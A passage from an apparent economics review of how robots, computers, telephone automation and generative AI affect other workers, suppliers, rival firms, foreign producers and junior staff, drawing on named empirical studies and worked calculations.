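Existing factory workers became more likely to stay at their plant. About three-quarters of this increase came from workers who changed occupations within the plant, usually to one with less routine work and higher typical pay. Those who had to leave often lost earnings. Managers and technical scientists, whose work complements robots, earned more.

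Starting in services may not have hurt young people. In the more exposed regions, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree grew, while the share who had completed an apprenticeship shrank. Young workers there also held jobs with less routine work. Dauth and colleagues therefore think the overall effect on the young could even be positive, though they did not compare the lifetime earnings of the two paths.

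### Computers and local spending across Europe

Computers and other digital technologies replaced routine work in offices as well as factories. Routine work follows a set procedure that a programmer can write down. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, studied its decline in 238 regions of 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They counted clerks and machine operators as routine workers, who made up 22% of employment in the average region, with a range of 13% to 34%.

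The study divided each region's economy into two sectors. The tradable sector, which includes manufacturing, transport and finance, can sell to other regions. The non-tradable sector, which includes shops, restaurants, construction, schools and hospitals, serves local people. In a region that started with 25% of its workers in routine jobs, tradable employment grew on average 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points a year more slowly than in a region that started with 15%, while non-tradable employment grew 1.8 to 2.7 points a year faster. Total employment grew at about the same rate in both.

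These comparisons do not give a total for Europe, so Gregory and colleagues built a model with three channels. First, machines replace routine workers, which lowers costs. Second, prices fall as a result, so the tradable sector sells more and needs more labour. Third, the extra sales raise local incomes, and people spend part of the increase on local services such as shops and restaurants.

| Channel | Labour demand at unchanged pay (millions of jobs) | Employment after pay adjusts (millions of jobs) |
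|---|---|---|
| Machines replace routine workers | −22.3 | −6.0 |
| Cheaper products sell more | +33.6 | +9.1 |
| Extra income is spent locally | +49.8 | +16.6 |
| Total | +61.1 | +19.6 |

The first column shows how many more or fewer workers employers would want if wages stayed the same. The numbers in the second column are smaller because they allow for wage changes. For example, when employers want more workers than are available, they have to offer higher pay, so they hire fewer than they had planned.

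Most of the gain goes to people outside the automated jobs, but it is calculated rather than counted, and it depends heavily on how buyers respond to prices. Gregory and colleagues estimated that when a region's products become 1% cheaper, it sells about 1.5% more of them. In the model, cheaper products therefore bring back 1.5 times as much labour demand as the machines removed (22.3 × 1.5 ≈ 33.6). The effect of local spending is about 1.5 times the effect of cheaper products, because the non-tradable sector employs about 1.5 times as many people as the tradable one. If buyers had responded half as strongly, both gains would have been half as large.

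The result also depends on who receives the profits and where they spend them. The model's main version assumes that all income from a region's sales, minus the cost of the machines, stays in the region. If instead only wages are spent there and profits leave Europe, the total gain in labour demand is about half as large.

Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the net gain in employment could be anywhere from 4 million to 102 million jobs. Where the model implied that the employment rate would grow one percentage point more than elsewhere, it actually grew 0.3 to 0.5 points more. This supports the model's estimates of differences between regions more than its estimate of the total, which also includes effects common to all regions. The journal version by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022) again finds net job growth alongside strong displacement.

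### Why do the results differ?

The type of technology explains part of the disagreement. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that, among the same American zones, those with more investment in computers and other information technology had no worse employment and tended to have faster pay growth. Computers help many workers as well as replacing some, while a welding robot mostly replaces welders. A study of all routine-replacing technology in Europe could therefore find gains even if robots alone caused losses.

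A likely reason for the difference between the United States and Germany is that German factory workers kept their jobs and incomes. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany, which limited the damage to other local businesses. A shop loses little trade if a nearby plant shrinks by not replacing retirees. The type of technology can't explain the difference, since both studies concern robots.

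Labour institutions may have helped. In regions where union membership was above the median, workers' tendency to stay at their plant was twice as strong. Manufacturing employment there fell by 0.26% for each additional robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.75% in the other regions. The margins of error are too wide to establish this difference with confidence, and the regions may have differed in other ways. Strong unions would explain why German shops did not lose customers, but not why business services grew.

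Exports may be one reason for that growth. The gains in other industries came mainly from robots in car manufacturing, and Germany sells many of its cars abroad. A carmaker that cuts its costs can win customers worldwide, and then needs more IT support, security and cleaning at home. American carmakers also cut their costs, but nearby services did not grow in the same way.

The two European studies differ more on the source of the new jobs than on the totals. Gregory and colleagues attribute most of the new jobs to households spending more on local services, but in Germany, robots had little effect on employment in consumer services, construction and the public sector. The German growth was in business services, most of which Gregory and colleagues class as tradable. Their estimate covers more countries and technologies, so both results could be right, but the German data do not confirm that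 household spending created the jobs that replaced those lost.

Germany's result of about zero is also only a relative effect. Regions with many robots did about as well as regions with few, but the country as a whole could still have gained or lost jobs.

### Who filled the new service jobs?

Low-paid service work, such as cleaning, serving food, caring for people and guarding buildings, grew in the United States while computers were taking over routine jobs. This work is hard to automate because it requires physical presence and constant small adjustments. *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2009) found that between 1980 and 2005, local labour markets that had specialised in routine work adopted more information technology than others, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service occupations.

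One explanation for the growth in service jobs is that people who could no longer get routine jobs took service jobs instead. This ripple effect should hold down pay in services. The other explanation is that better-paid households bought more services. A software engineer who earns more and works longer hours, for example, may eat out more often and pay for childcare. This extra demand should raise both employment and pay in services.

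Autor and Dorn found that earnings in the routine-heavy areas grew at both the top and the bottom of the distribution, relative to the middle. If displaced workers had simply crowded into a fixed amount of service work, pay at the bottom should have fallen behind, so demand for that work must have grown enough to offset the crowding. Skilled workers also moved into these areas, which fits the idea that richer households were buying more.

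But the two explanations are compatible, and Autor and Dorn's account combines them. Automation makes goods cheaper and pushes less-educated workers out of routine jobs. Consumers like variety, so they spend some of the money they save on additional services, which the displaced workers supply. This can happen even if the customers aren't rich, and it doesn't mean that the displaced workers did well. A machine operator who becomes a cleaner may take a large pay cut even while cleaners' pay is rising.

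The same reasoning helps to explain the losses in American areas with many robots. Service jobs grew where routine work declined and highly paid workers arrived. But in the areas with many robots, wages fell, profits went elsewhere and graduates gained nothing, so residents had little extra to spend on services.

### When telephone exchanges became mechanical

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators in the United States usually connected calls by hand, plugging a cord into a switchboard to join the two lines. Most operators were young women, and this was one of the most common jobs open to them. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, so that callers could dial numbers themselves.

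AT&T replaced manual telephone exchanges with dialling at different times in different cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this timing to compare census records from cities before and after the change with those from cities that still had manual exchanges. The case is unusually clear because one employer eliminated most operator jobs in a city almost at once, on a known date, whereas robots and computers spread over many years and changed many jobs a little.

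The existing operators suffered most. Ten years later, they were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped working. Many women changed their surname when they married, which made them hard to trace from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled by genealogists to link a woman's records under both names.

The next cohort of young women did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as women of the same age in cities without mechanical exchanges. Far fewer became operators, but more became secretaries or typists, or took lower-paid service jobs such as restaurant work. Some of these occupations had hardly existed before. Women who had not yet trained or built up seniority as operators had less to lose and could choose a different job from the start.

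The occupations that hired women who would otherwise have become operators must have grown. If the number of secretarial jobs had been fixed, each woman who became a secretary instead of an operator would have kept another applicant out, and fewer young women would have had jobs overall. Employers in the mechanised cities seem to have created more jobs partly because more suitable applicants were available. A national boom in office work can't fully explain the growth, because it would have helped women in the comparison cities too.

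The effect on pay is less clear. The US census did not collect data on wages until 1940, so pay for secretaries and waitresses could have fallen unnoticed after the extra applicants arrived, even though employment held up. The comparison between cities also leaves out any benefit that cheaper or faster calls brought to the whole country.

### From factories and switchboards to office work

In all of these cases, much of the effect on other workers was in service jobs, and it depended on whether nearby businesses or households bought more services. German carmakers bought more business services, and households in American cities with many routine jobs bought more personal services. In American areas that adopted robots, neither kind of spending rose enough to make up for the lost wages.

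The effects also differed widely by age, which employment totals don't show. In Germany, existing factory workers mostly kept their jobs and young people started work elsewhere. At the telephone exchanges, existing workers lost most, while the next cohort found other work. Early evidence on generative AI looks more like the German pattern, since the employment gap among young Americans in exposed occupations comes from reduced hiring rather than more layoffs. The German case suggests these young people could do well in other work, but only if employers elsewhere expand.

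It is risky to assume that generative AI will affect local workers as earlier automation did, because earlier automation mostly took over manual and routine work, often outside the large office cities. Robots were concentrated in places such as Detroit and Wolfsburg, the home of Volkswagen. The studies of computers include clerks, but not the many professionals whose work generative AI can now do. Some of the work that absorbed people during earlier automation is also exposed to generative AI. Young women who could not become telephone operators could become typists, and the business services that grew in Germany included IT.

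## What did earlier automation do to suppliers, customers, rivals and foreign producers?

When a factory automates, it can charge customers less, change what it orders from suppliers, and take sales from competitors at home or abroad. Comparisons of local labour markets mostly miss these effects, because the affected firms are often in other regions. Economists instead trace which industries buy from one another, which firms sell the same products, and which countries trade.

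### How a cost cut changes orders elsewhere

Suppose a country's carmakers buy all of its steel, which makes up 20% of the cost of a car. New machinery lets the steel mills produce each tonne with 10% fewer workers. Wages are half the cost of steel, so if the machinery costs almost nothing and the mills pass on the whole saving, steel becomes 5% cheaper and cars become 1% cheaper. What happens to jobs then depends on how many more cars people buy:

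| Industry | Jobs before | Change if car sales rise 2% | Change if car sales rise 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 10,000 | −820 | −910 |
| Car plants | 40,000 | +800 | +400 |
| Tyre makers | 5,000 | +100 | +50 |
| Iron mines | 2,000 | +40 | +20 |
| Total | 57,000 | +120 | −440 |

If car sales rise by 2%, the car plants hire almost as many people as the mills lay off. Tyre makers and iron ore mines have no new machinery and buy no steel, but they hire to meet extra orders, so total employment rises slightly. If car sales rise by only 1%, the country loses 440 jobs. If the mills keep the whole saving as profit, car prices stay the same, and 1,000 steelworkers lose their jobs while the other three industries add none.

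The table leaves out car buyers' other spending. When they buy 2% more cars at a 1% lower price, they spend about 1% more on cars. Unless their incomes rise, they have to spend less on other things, which reduces employment in other industries.

An input-output table extends the price calculation to a whole economy. If s lists what each industry saves per dollar of its sales, prices eventually fall by (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹s. A is the table of spending per dollar of sales, and Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The swap is needed because savings pass from seller to buyer, the opposite direction to orders. The formula also includes later rounds of savings. If the mills spend 1% of their revenue on vehicles, cheaper cars reduce the cost of steel by a further 0.01%.

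### Four decades of productivity growth

*Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) is the fullest attempt to add up these effects, covering 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Autor and Salomons measured technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery makes 3% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%.

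Statisticians calculate an industry's productivity partly from its employment, so an error in the employment figures could create a false link between the two. To avoid this, Autor and Salomons used the industry's average productivity growth in the other countries. They related employment in French banks, for example, to the productivity of banks everywhere except France. Their main equation has this form:

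employment growth = b · (own productivity growth) + s · (suppliers' productivity growth) + k · (customers' productivity growth) + controls + error

Productivity growth in an industry, its suppliers and its customers is measured over the current year and the five before it. The supplier and customer figures are averages that give more weight to industries with closer links in the input-output table. When an industry's own productivity growth was one standard deviation faster, its employment fell by 0.95% relative to other industries. When its suppliers' productivity growth was one standard deviation faster, its employment rose by 0.97%. Faster productivity growth among its customers had no measurable effect.

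Productivity growth also raises national income, and people spend the extra money on the products of many industries. Autor and Salomons estimated this effect separately. They found that employment in an industry typically grew by about 0.6% when the rest of the country's economy grew by 1%, and they combined this figure with an estimate of how much productivity growth had added to national output.

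They did the same calculations for the labour share, the part of the value an industry adds that goes to workers as pay. Over the 37 years, the estimated effects on the national totals were approximately:

| Channel | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Industries with rising productivity | −8% | −5% |
| Industries that buy from them | +13% | about 0 |
| Industries that sell to them | +2% | −2% |
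| Higher national income | +11% | −1% |
| Change in the mix of industries | not included | −2% |
| Total | +18% | −10% |

Industries that became more productive lost jobs, but the industries that bought from them gained even more. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport contributed a lot to these gains because they supply many service businesses, which employ a large share of workers. Manufacturers of chemicals, metals and electrical equipment also contributed, mainly because their productivity rose fast.

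Suppliers gained little, probably because an industry that becomes more productive sells more but at a lower price, so the amount it spends on supplies may hardly change. The iron mines in the steel example gained only because each tonne of steel still needed as much ore as before.

Although more people had work, the labour share, which is the part of the economy's output that goes to workers, fell. Nothing made up for the loss in the improving industries, and the total fall was a tenth, or about 6 percentage points from an average of 67%. Part of it came from real estate's growing share of the economy, because most income in that industry goes to property owners rather than staff. Industries with more productive suppliers gained jobs, but their total wage bill did not measurably rise.

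In the 1970s, industries with faster productivity growth had no measurable fall in their labour share, but from the 1980s their labour share fell measurably. Technology may have begun to replace workers more often than it helped them, though this does not explain why the labour share fell even faster in the 2000s.

### Is productivity growth the same thing as automation?

Total factor productivity rises for many reasons besides automation. In the discussion published with the paper by Autor and Salomons, the economist Martin Baily argued that much of the growth in retail productivity came from large stores replacing small shops, which can put shop assistants out of work without any automation.

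Measured productivity also often falls, which is hard to explain if productivity represents technology. It fell in 36% of the annual observations for individual industries. Over the whole period, it fell by about 0.9% a year in hotels and restaurants, though their equipment is very unlikely to have become worse. In a published comment, John Haltiwanger calculated that productivity fell over the long run in 45% of the US industries. Possible causes include measurement error and regulation. Innovation can also lower productivity for a time, when many new firms try out ideas and most fail.

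Autor and Salomons acknowledge that their measure cannot separate automation from other progress. As a check, they replaced productivity with the number of patents and how often later patents cited them. Industries with more patents also tended to lose jobs and see their labour share fall, though these estimates are much less precise. They used only the industries' own patents, so the check does not test the gains among customers or from higher national income.

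The estimated gain from higher national income is the least reliable. Output and employment rise together for many reasons, such as population growth or rising exports. In another published comment, Richard Rogerson pointed out that total employment also depends on how much people want to work. If productivity raises pay, some people work more because each hour earns more, while others work less because they can afford to. In a standard model where these responses cancel out, productivity growth moves workers between industries but does not raise total employment.

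Rogerson also doubted that the method can separate an industry's own progress from its suppliers' progress, because the productivity measure already includes some of the suppliers' gains. The estimates are therefore better evidence of where jobs moved than of how many jobs technology created.

### When one firm's robots cost another firm's workers their jobs

The 8% loss in industries with rising productivity is the net result across all their firms, some of which grew. In firm-level data, firms that buy robots often hire more people, while their competitors shrink.

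*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers in Spain from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20% to 25% more and employed about 10% more people than comparable firms without robots. But when firms with robots went from making none of their industry's sales to making half, firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs and were more likely to close.

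The difference is even larger in the raw data. Among firms that Koch and colleagues could follow for the whole period, those that adopted robots by 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while those that never adopted robots had over 20% fewer. Robots did not cause the whole difference, because the adopters were already larger and more productive.

*Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019), a commentary from the US technology think tank ITIF, cited the gain at firms that adopted robots as evidence that automation is not a general threat to workers. But the same Spanish study also reports job losses at other firms. Those losses may inflate the 10% figure, since it comes from a comparison with firms that had no robots.

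French data allow a rough calculation of the total effect on an industry. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identifies 598 firms that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 among 55,390 manufacturers. These firms made up only 1% of manufacturers but employed 20% of the workers. The average adopter's employment, measured in hours of work, grew by about 11% more than that of similar firms. The difference falls to about 5% when larger firms are given more weight because they employ more people.

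To find the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues used the fact that many firms sell several kinds of product. Of two similar furniture makers, for example, one might also sell metal shelving in a market where many rivals have robots. The researchers measured the share of sales in each firm's markets that went to other firms that had adopted robots. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%.

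They then added up the gains and losses:

- Adopters employed 20% of workers, and their own robots raised their employment by an estimated 3.5% once the researchers allowed for competitors' robots. This adds 0.20 × 3.5% = 0.7% to total employment.
- The average exposure to competitors' robots, giving more weight to larger firms, was about 15.6%. Each point of exposure reduced employment by 0.25%, which takes away 15.6 × 0.25% = 3.9%.

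Employment falls by a net 3.2%. In an industry with 1,000 workers, robots would add 7 jobs at the firms that buy them and eliminate 39 at competing firms. A researcher who looked only at the adopters would miss the losses.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the loss at competitors runs from about 0.6% to 7.2%. With broader industry groups as controls, the net loss is only 1.2%. In a comparison of whole industries, employment fell by 1.4% to 2.6% more for every 20 percentage points of robot adoption. These estimates all point to a loss, but they leave out jobs that cheaper products may have created in other industries.

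Some evidence suggests that customers paid less. Exporters that adopted robots cut their export prices by an estimated 1% to 6% more than other exporters did, though the 1% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lower prices would explain why competitors lost sales and why Autor and Salomons found job gains in customer industries.

The French study also shows how an industry's labour share can fall even when most of its firms have no robots. The labour share rose on average at firms that did not buy robots, but it fell at the adopters, which were already large and grew faster than the others. Across French manufacturing, the labour share fell by 0.9 percentage points in five years, mainly because of the adopters.

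### How robots affect workers in poorer countries

Some of the competitors that lose sales are abroad. For decades, firms in rich countries moved work to lower-wage countries such as Mexico. Robots can make it cheaper to bring that work home, a move economists call reshoring. But a firm that cuts its costs may also sell more, and so buy more foreign parts.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, found that robots used abroad reduced employment in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. The study uses a shift-share design based on where export production was located at the start of the period, so the loss is relative to less exposed parts of Mexico.

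*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* examines Mexican exports from 2004 to 2014 and finds that for each additional robot per thousand US workers, exports per worker from Mexico to the United States grew by 6.7% less. The actual increase was about half a robot per thousand workers, which implies a loss of about 3.4%. The number of people in paid employment did not change measurably, nor did the number in manufacturing. In manufacturing, two opposite effects cancelled out, so some workers may have lost their jobs even though the total stayed the same.

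A comparison across many countries and industries suggests that robots increase trade with poorer countries. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2023) found in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* that when an industry in a rich country used more robots, the country imported more of that industry's goods from less developed countries, and its exports to those countries rose even more. Artuc, Bastos and colleagues write in *Robots and trade* that workers in poorer countries can benefit because goods become cheaper and robot-using firms buy more parts and materials.

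Both findings can be true, because the same robot can reduce one kind of import and increase another. Suppose an American company makes 100,000 washing machines a year. For each machine, it buys a $10 metal frame from one Mexican town and a $60 motor from another. It then installs robots that make the frames in the United States, cuts its price and sells 120,000 machines. The town that makes frames loses $1 million in orders, while the town that makes motors gains $1.2 million. Total imports from Mexico rise by $200,000, but people in the first town still lose their jobs and may not be able to move to the second.

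If the company had sold only 110,000 machines, the motor town would have gained $600,000 and total imports would have fallen by $400,000. The result depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price and how many foreign parts the product still needs. The new orders may also go to a different country. If the motors come from Vietnam, Mexico loses the full $1 million even though total imports from poorer countries increase.

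More trade may not create more jobs in the poorer country. If the American company also sells its cheaper machines in Mexico, Mexican households save money, but Mexican washing machine makers may lose customers. This matters because the estimated rise in exports to poorer countries is stronger than the rise in imports from them.

Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers used a model to estimate the combined effect. In their simulations, robots in rich countries may raise both wages and living standards in poorer ones. In the rich countries, living standards rise but wages fall at first, and wages are likely to recover only if robots become even cheaper. These are model predictions, and they do not show how long a displaced worker in Mexico would wait for another job.

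### Which links change the verdict?

The jobs in customer industries matter most for total employment. If Rogerson's criticism is right and the 11% gain from higher national income should not count, total employment still rises by about 7% (−8 + 13 + 2). But if the gain in customer industries was also only half as large as estimated, the total gain is almost zero. The extra orders for suppliers are too small to change the conclusion. None of the links reverses the fall in the labour share, so even the most favourable estimate for jobs does not show that workers received their full share of the gains.

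Counting rival firms turns a small job gain in French manufacturing into a loss. To offset that loss, other French industries would have had to add about 32 jobs for every 1,000 in manufacturing. Nobody has measured whether they did. Autor and Salomons's results suggest that cheaper products can create that many jobs elsewhere, but their estimate covers every kind of productivity growth, and robots may replace more labour for each dollar saved than other advances do.

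The effects abroad are large enough to matter for particular export towns, but the evidence does not show whether poorer countries as a whole gained or lost jobs. A rich country's employment figures exclude workers abroad. If robots bring 100 jobs home from Mexico, the United States records 100 new jobs, even if the two countries together have no more jobs than before.

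## What happens to colleagues in firms that adopt generative AI?

When a firm uses AI for part of one group's work, its demand for other workers can rise or fall. In the accounting firm, new clients give the four accountants more work to review, but the firm may also reorganise the work so that it needs fewer people.

If the workload grows by 5% but the tool also cuts the time for each review by 10%, the firm needs only 4 × 1.05 × 0.9 = 3.78 accountants. The workload would have to grow by 11% to keep all four busy. If the accountants instead take over phone calls from the clerks who left, the firm needs more of their hours, but for less skilled work.

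### Growth at firms that adopted earlier AI

The most detailed evidence on these opposing forces largely predates generative AI. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied US listed companies with data from 2010 to 2023. In those years, companies used AI mostly for analytical work such as forecasting sales and flagging fraud.

They measured exposure separately for each firm and task. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify employees who build AI systems, and a language model to extract what each system does from the job descriptions. This produced a list of over a million uses of AI. They compared the wording of each use with about 20,000 tasks in O\*NET, and counted a use as relevant to a task if the match was among the closest 5% of all pairs. A task's exposure is the share of the firm's AI uses that are relevant to it. Unlike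 the β score, this measures AI that the firm has built, so two people with the same job title at different firms can have different scores. JPMorgan Chase's AI for financial forecasting matched accountants' tasks, while Walmart's AI for pricing and supply chains matched purchasing managers' tasks.

Hampole and colleagues also examined job advertisements, because similar wording doesn't prove that AI replaces anyone. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, firms reduced the share of required skills related to it by about 2% over five years, compared with other tasks in the same job.

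What happens to the whole job depends on two numbers:

average exposure: m = Σ wⱼeⱼ

concentration: C = Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − m)²

Here eⱼ is the exposure of task j, and wⱼ is the task's importance, with the weights summing to 1. Hampole and colleagues multiplied both numbers by log(1 + N), where N is the firm's number of AI uses, so both are larger at firms with more AI uses.

Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI but differ in how concentrated that exposure is. If a job has five equally important tasks, each with an exposure of 0.2, its average exposure is 0.2 and its concentration is 0. If one task instead has an exposure of 1 and the other four have 0, the average is still 0.2 but the concentration is 0.16. A worker in the first job has no unaffected task to turn to. In the second job, AI may take over one task, such as expense reports, and leave the worker more time for the other four.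 If those tasks are valuable enough, the firm may even want more such workers. Telemarketers and sales managers have similar average exposure to AI for customer service, but sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller job losses for them.

The estimates match this reasoning:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in a job's employment at the firm over five years |
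|---|---|
| Average exposure of the job's tasks | −10% to −16% |
| Concentration in a few tasks | +7.5% to +9% |
| The firm's overall use of AI | almost +20% |

A colleague none of whose tasks are exposed to AI benefits from the firm's growth without losing work to substitution. Across all jobs, the growth outweighed the loss. Over five years, total employment grew 6.8 percentage points more, and revenue 9.7 points more, at firms with one standard deviation more AI.

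Successful firms might have bought AI while growing for other reasons. To address this, the researchers used the universities where each firm had recruited in 2005–2009. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial companies, but State Street recruited mainly in New England and BNY Mellon mainly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one firm's usual universities later produced more AI specialists, that firm could adopt AI more cheaply for a reason unrelated to its own prospects. The results held when the researchers left out the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and high-tech industries.

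Growth at adopting firms offset most of the fall in demand for exposed occupations. The best-paid jobs were among the most exposed, and substitution alone would have cut their share of employment by about 7% over five years. With the effects of concentration and firm growth included, their share rose by about 3%. Within each firm, however, jobs near the 90th percentile of pay shrank by about 1.5%, while low-paid jobs grew by roughly 2%. Employment within firms therefore shifted somewhat towards colleagues whose tasks AI did not do.

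People with unexposed jobs at other employers did worse. Employment in food preparation and serving fell by 4.6% relative to the average. AI did almost none of this work, but relative employment fell because restaurants and similar employers, which rarely adopted AI, grew more slowly. These are all relative effects, so they do not show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Adopters may also have grown partly by taking business from rivals, as firms that adopted robots in France did.

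Pay followed a different pattern from employment. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) linked a Census Bureau survey of firms to tax records and compared colleagues at firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, mostly before generative AI. Pay in the most exposed tenth of occupations grew by 2% to 3% more than pay in other jobs at the same firm. But exposed workers lost out at firms that cut staff, where their pay growth was about 6 to 7 percentage points worse two years after adoption. The pay and employment results are compatible, since a firm may employ fewer analysts and pay the remaining ones more. However, a comparison between colleagues cannot show whether the less exposed ones gained or lost in absolute terms.

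### Fewer juniors, with no clear gain for seniors

Generative AI seems to have shifted the balance of staff towards senior workers at firms that adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. In the May 2026 version, they report that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to other firms, while the trend in senior employment hardly changed.

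The researchers count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. They searched almost 200 million advertisements for keywords, then used a language model to check whether each job involved this. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had placed such an advertisement. These were 3.7% of the firms but accounted for about 16% of the jobs. The method misses firms whose staff use chatbots but which have not advertised such a job. Those firms end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

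Junior employment at adopters began to fall behind that at non-adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Between late 2022 and early 2025, adopters' junior employment also fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The cause was slower hiring. Juniors who already worked at the adopters became less likely to leave, and slightly more of them were promoted. The fall in junior employment fits the payroll data, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap for young workers but not for experienced ones.

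Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and this trend did not visibly change after ChatGPT's release. If AI had made senior staff much more valuable, their employment should have grown even faster, unless they benefited through higher pay instead. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. They saw little sign that juniors were taking over senior work.

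Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that would have reduced junior hiring even without AI. They are larger, and technology companies cut back after the pandemic boom as interest rates rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms within the same industry and still found the decline. They also found no evidence that junior employment at adopters reacts differently to interest-rate changes.

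Timing is also a problem, because the main comparison treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it placed its first AI advertisement in 2024. Some of the decline therefore came before adoption. The researchers suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary.

In a separate analysis, the researchers aligned firms by the date of their first AI job advertisement. In the two years before the advertisement, junior employment followed a similar path at adopters and other firms. At adopters, it began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after two years. A national shock is unlikely to produce this pattern, since firms adopted at different times. But a firm might hire an AI specialist as part of a wider plan to run with fewer, more experienced people, in which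 case AI would explain only part of the decline.

### New tasks for Danish workers who don't use chatbots

In Denmark, chatbots have created extra work even for some people who never use them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

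Among people who had never used a chatbot at work, 4% reported new workloads because of the technology. For teachers, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI. This can happen even in a school that hasn't adopted AI, because students can use it on their own. Checking is a large part of the new work in other occupations too. About 35% of new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the organisation's work.

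The extra work did not measurably change pay or recorded hours. For chatbot users, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about as well as non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of all non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But recorded hours may miss some work, such as an evening a salaried teacher spends rereading suspicious essays.

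Employment also stayed level at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Young people's share of employment in Denmark's exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline. At those workplaces, the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 points due to adoption. Even a fall that large would explain only 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of the 0.6-point decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or employers who stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, may be responsible.

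These comparisons leave out any effect common to all workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects must be small, because adopters can affect others only if their own employment or pay changes. But a firm that keeps all its staff can still take business from rivals by cutting its fees.

### Why do the Danish and American results differ?

Chance probably doesn't explain why the Danish and American findings on junior workers conflict. Young people hold about 8% of the jobs in the Danish data. If the number of young workers fell by 9%, as junior employment did at American adopters, and nothing else changed, their share would fall by almost 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates. Timing doesn't explain the difference either, because the American decline had reached 9% by mid-2024 and the Danish records run to December of that year.

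The definition of adoption probably matters most. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs an employer very little, while hiring a specialist to build AI into the firm's work is a much larger commitment. Suppose a tenth of the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had also hired such a specialist and then employed 9% fewer young people. The average share of young people across all the workplaces that encouraged chatbots would fall by only about 0.07 percentage points, too little for Humlum and Vestergaard's study to detect. They did look at employers that also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff, and found no effect. But those employers may not have reorganised their work around AI.

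The data also differ, since the American study classifies workers by job seniority using online profiles, while the Danish one uses age and official records. Labour institutions could affect pay in particular, because collective agreements cover far more workers in Denmark. But most workers in the Danish study negotiate their pay every year, and the researchers found no effect on pay even in occupations where employers set it individually. Hiring and firing costs are also about as low in Denmark as in the United States.

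Hampole and colleagues found that firms adopting AI grew, while Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters employed fewer juniors. These two American studies of employment conflict less than they seem to, because Hampole and colleagues did not separate junior from senior workers. Both studies identify adopters by their specialist AI staff, but the technology changed between them. Earlier AI mostly made predictions, while generative AI can write a first draft or debug code, which is often a junior's job.

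### Gains across whole industries

An industry can gain jobs even if some of its firms hire fewer juniors. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) compares the same industries across states, using records of nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. The oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff in Texas than in Oklahoma, so its exposure to AI differs between the two states. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, output rose by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a human to work with it, but did not measurably change where AI can work alone.

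These totals include new firms and people who moved between employers, which studies of existing firms can miss. But they do not show whether the gains went to colleagues of people whose work AI did or to others in the industry. In a ProMarket article, Makridis and Johnston add that the job gains were concentrated in states where workers change jobs often. In states with low turnover, there was no effect on employment. People who stayed in the same job may therefore have gained less than those who moved.

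Workers also received a smaller share of the extra output than usual. The article reports that output rose by about 10%, compared with 7% in the paper, and that total pay rose by 4.8%. If pay normally makes up 60% of output, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar (0.6 × 4.8 ≈ 2.9 of the 10 points), or about 41 cents using the paper's figure. The labour share would fall from 60% to between 57% and 59%, a smaller drop than the five percentage points stated in the article.

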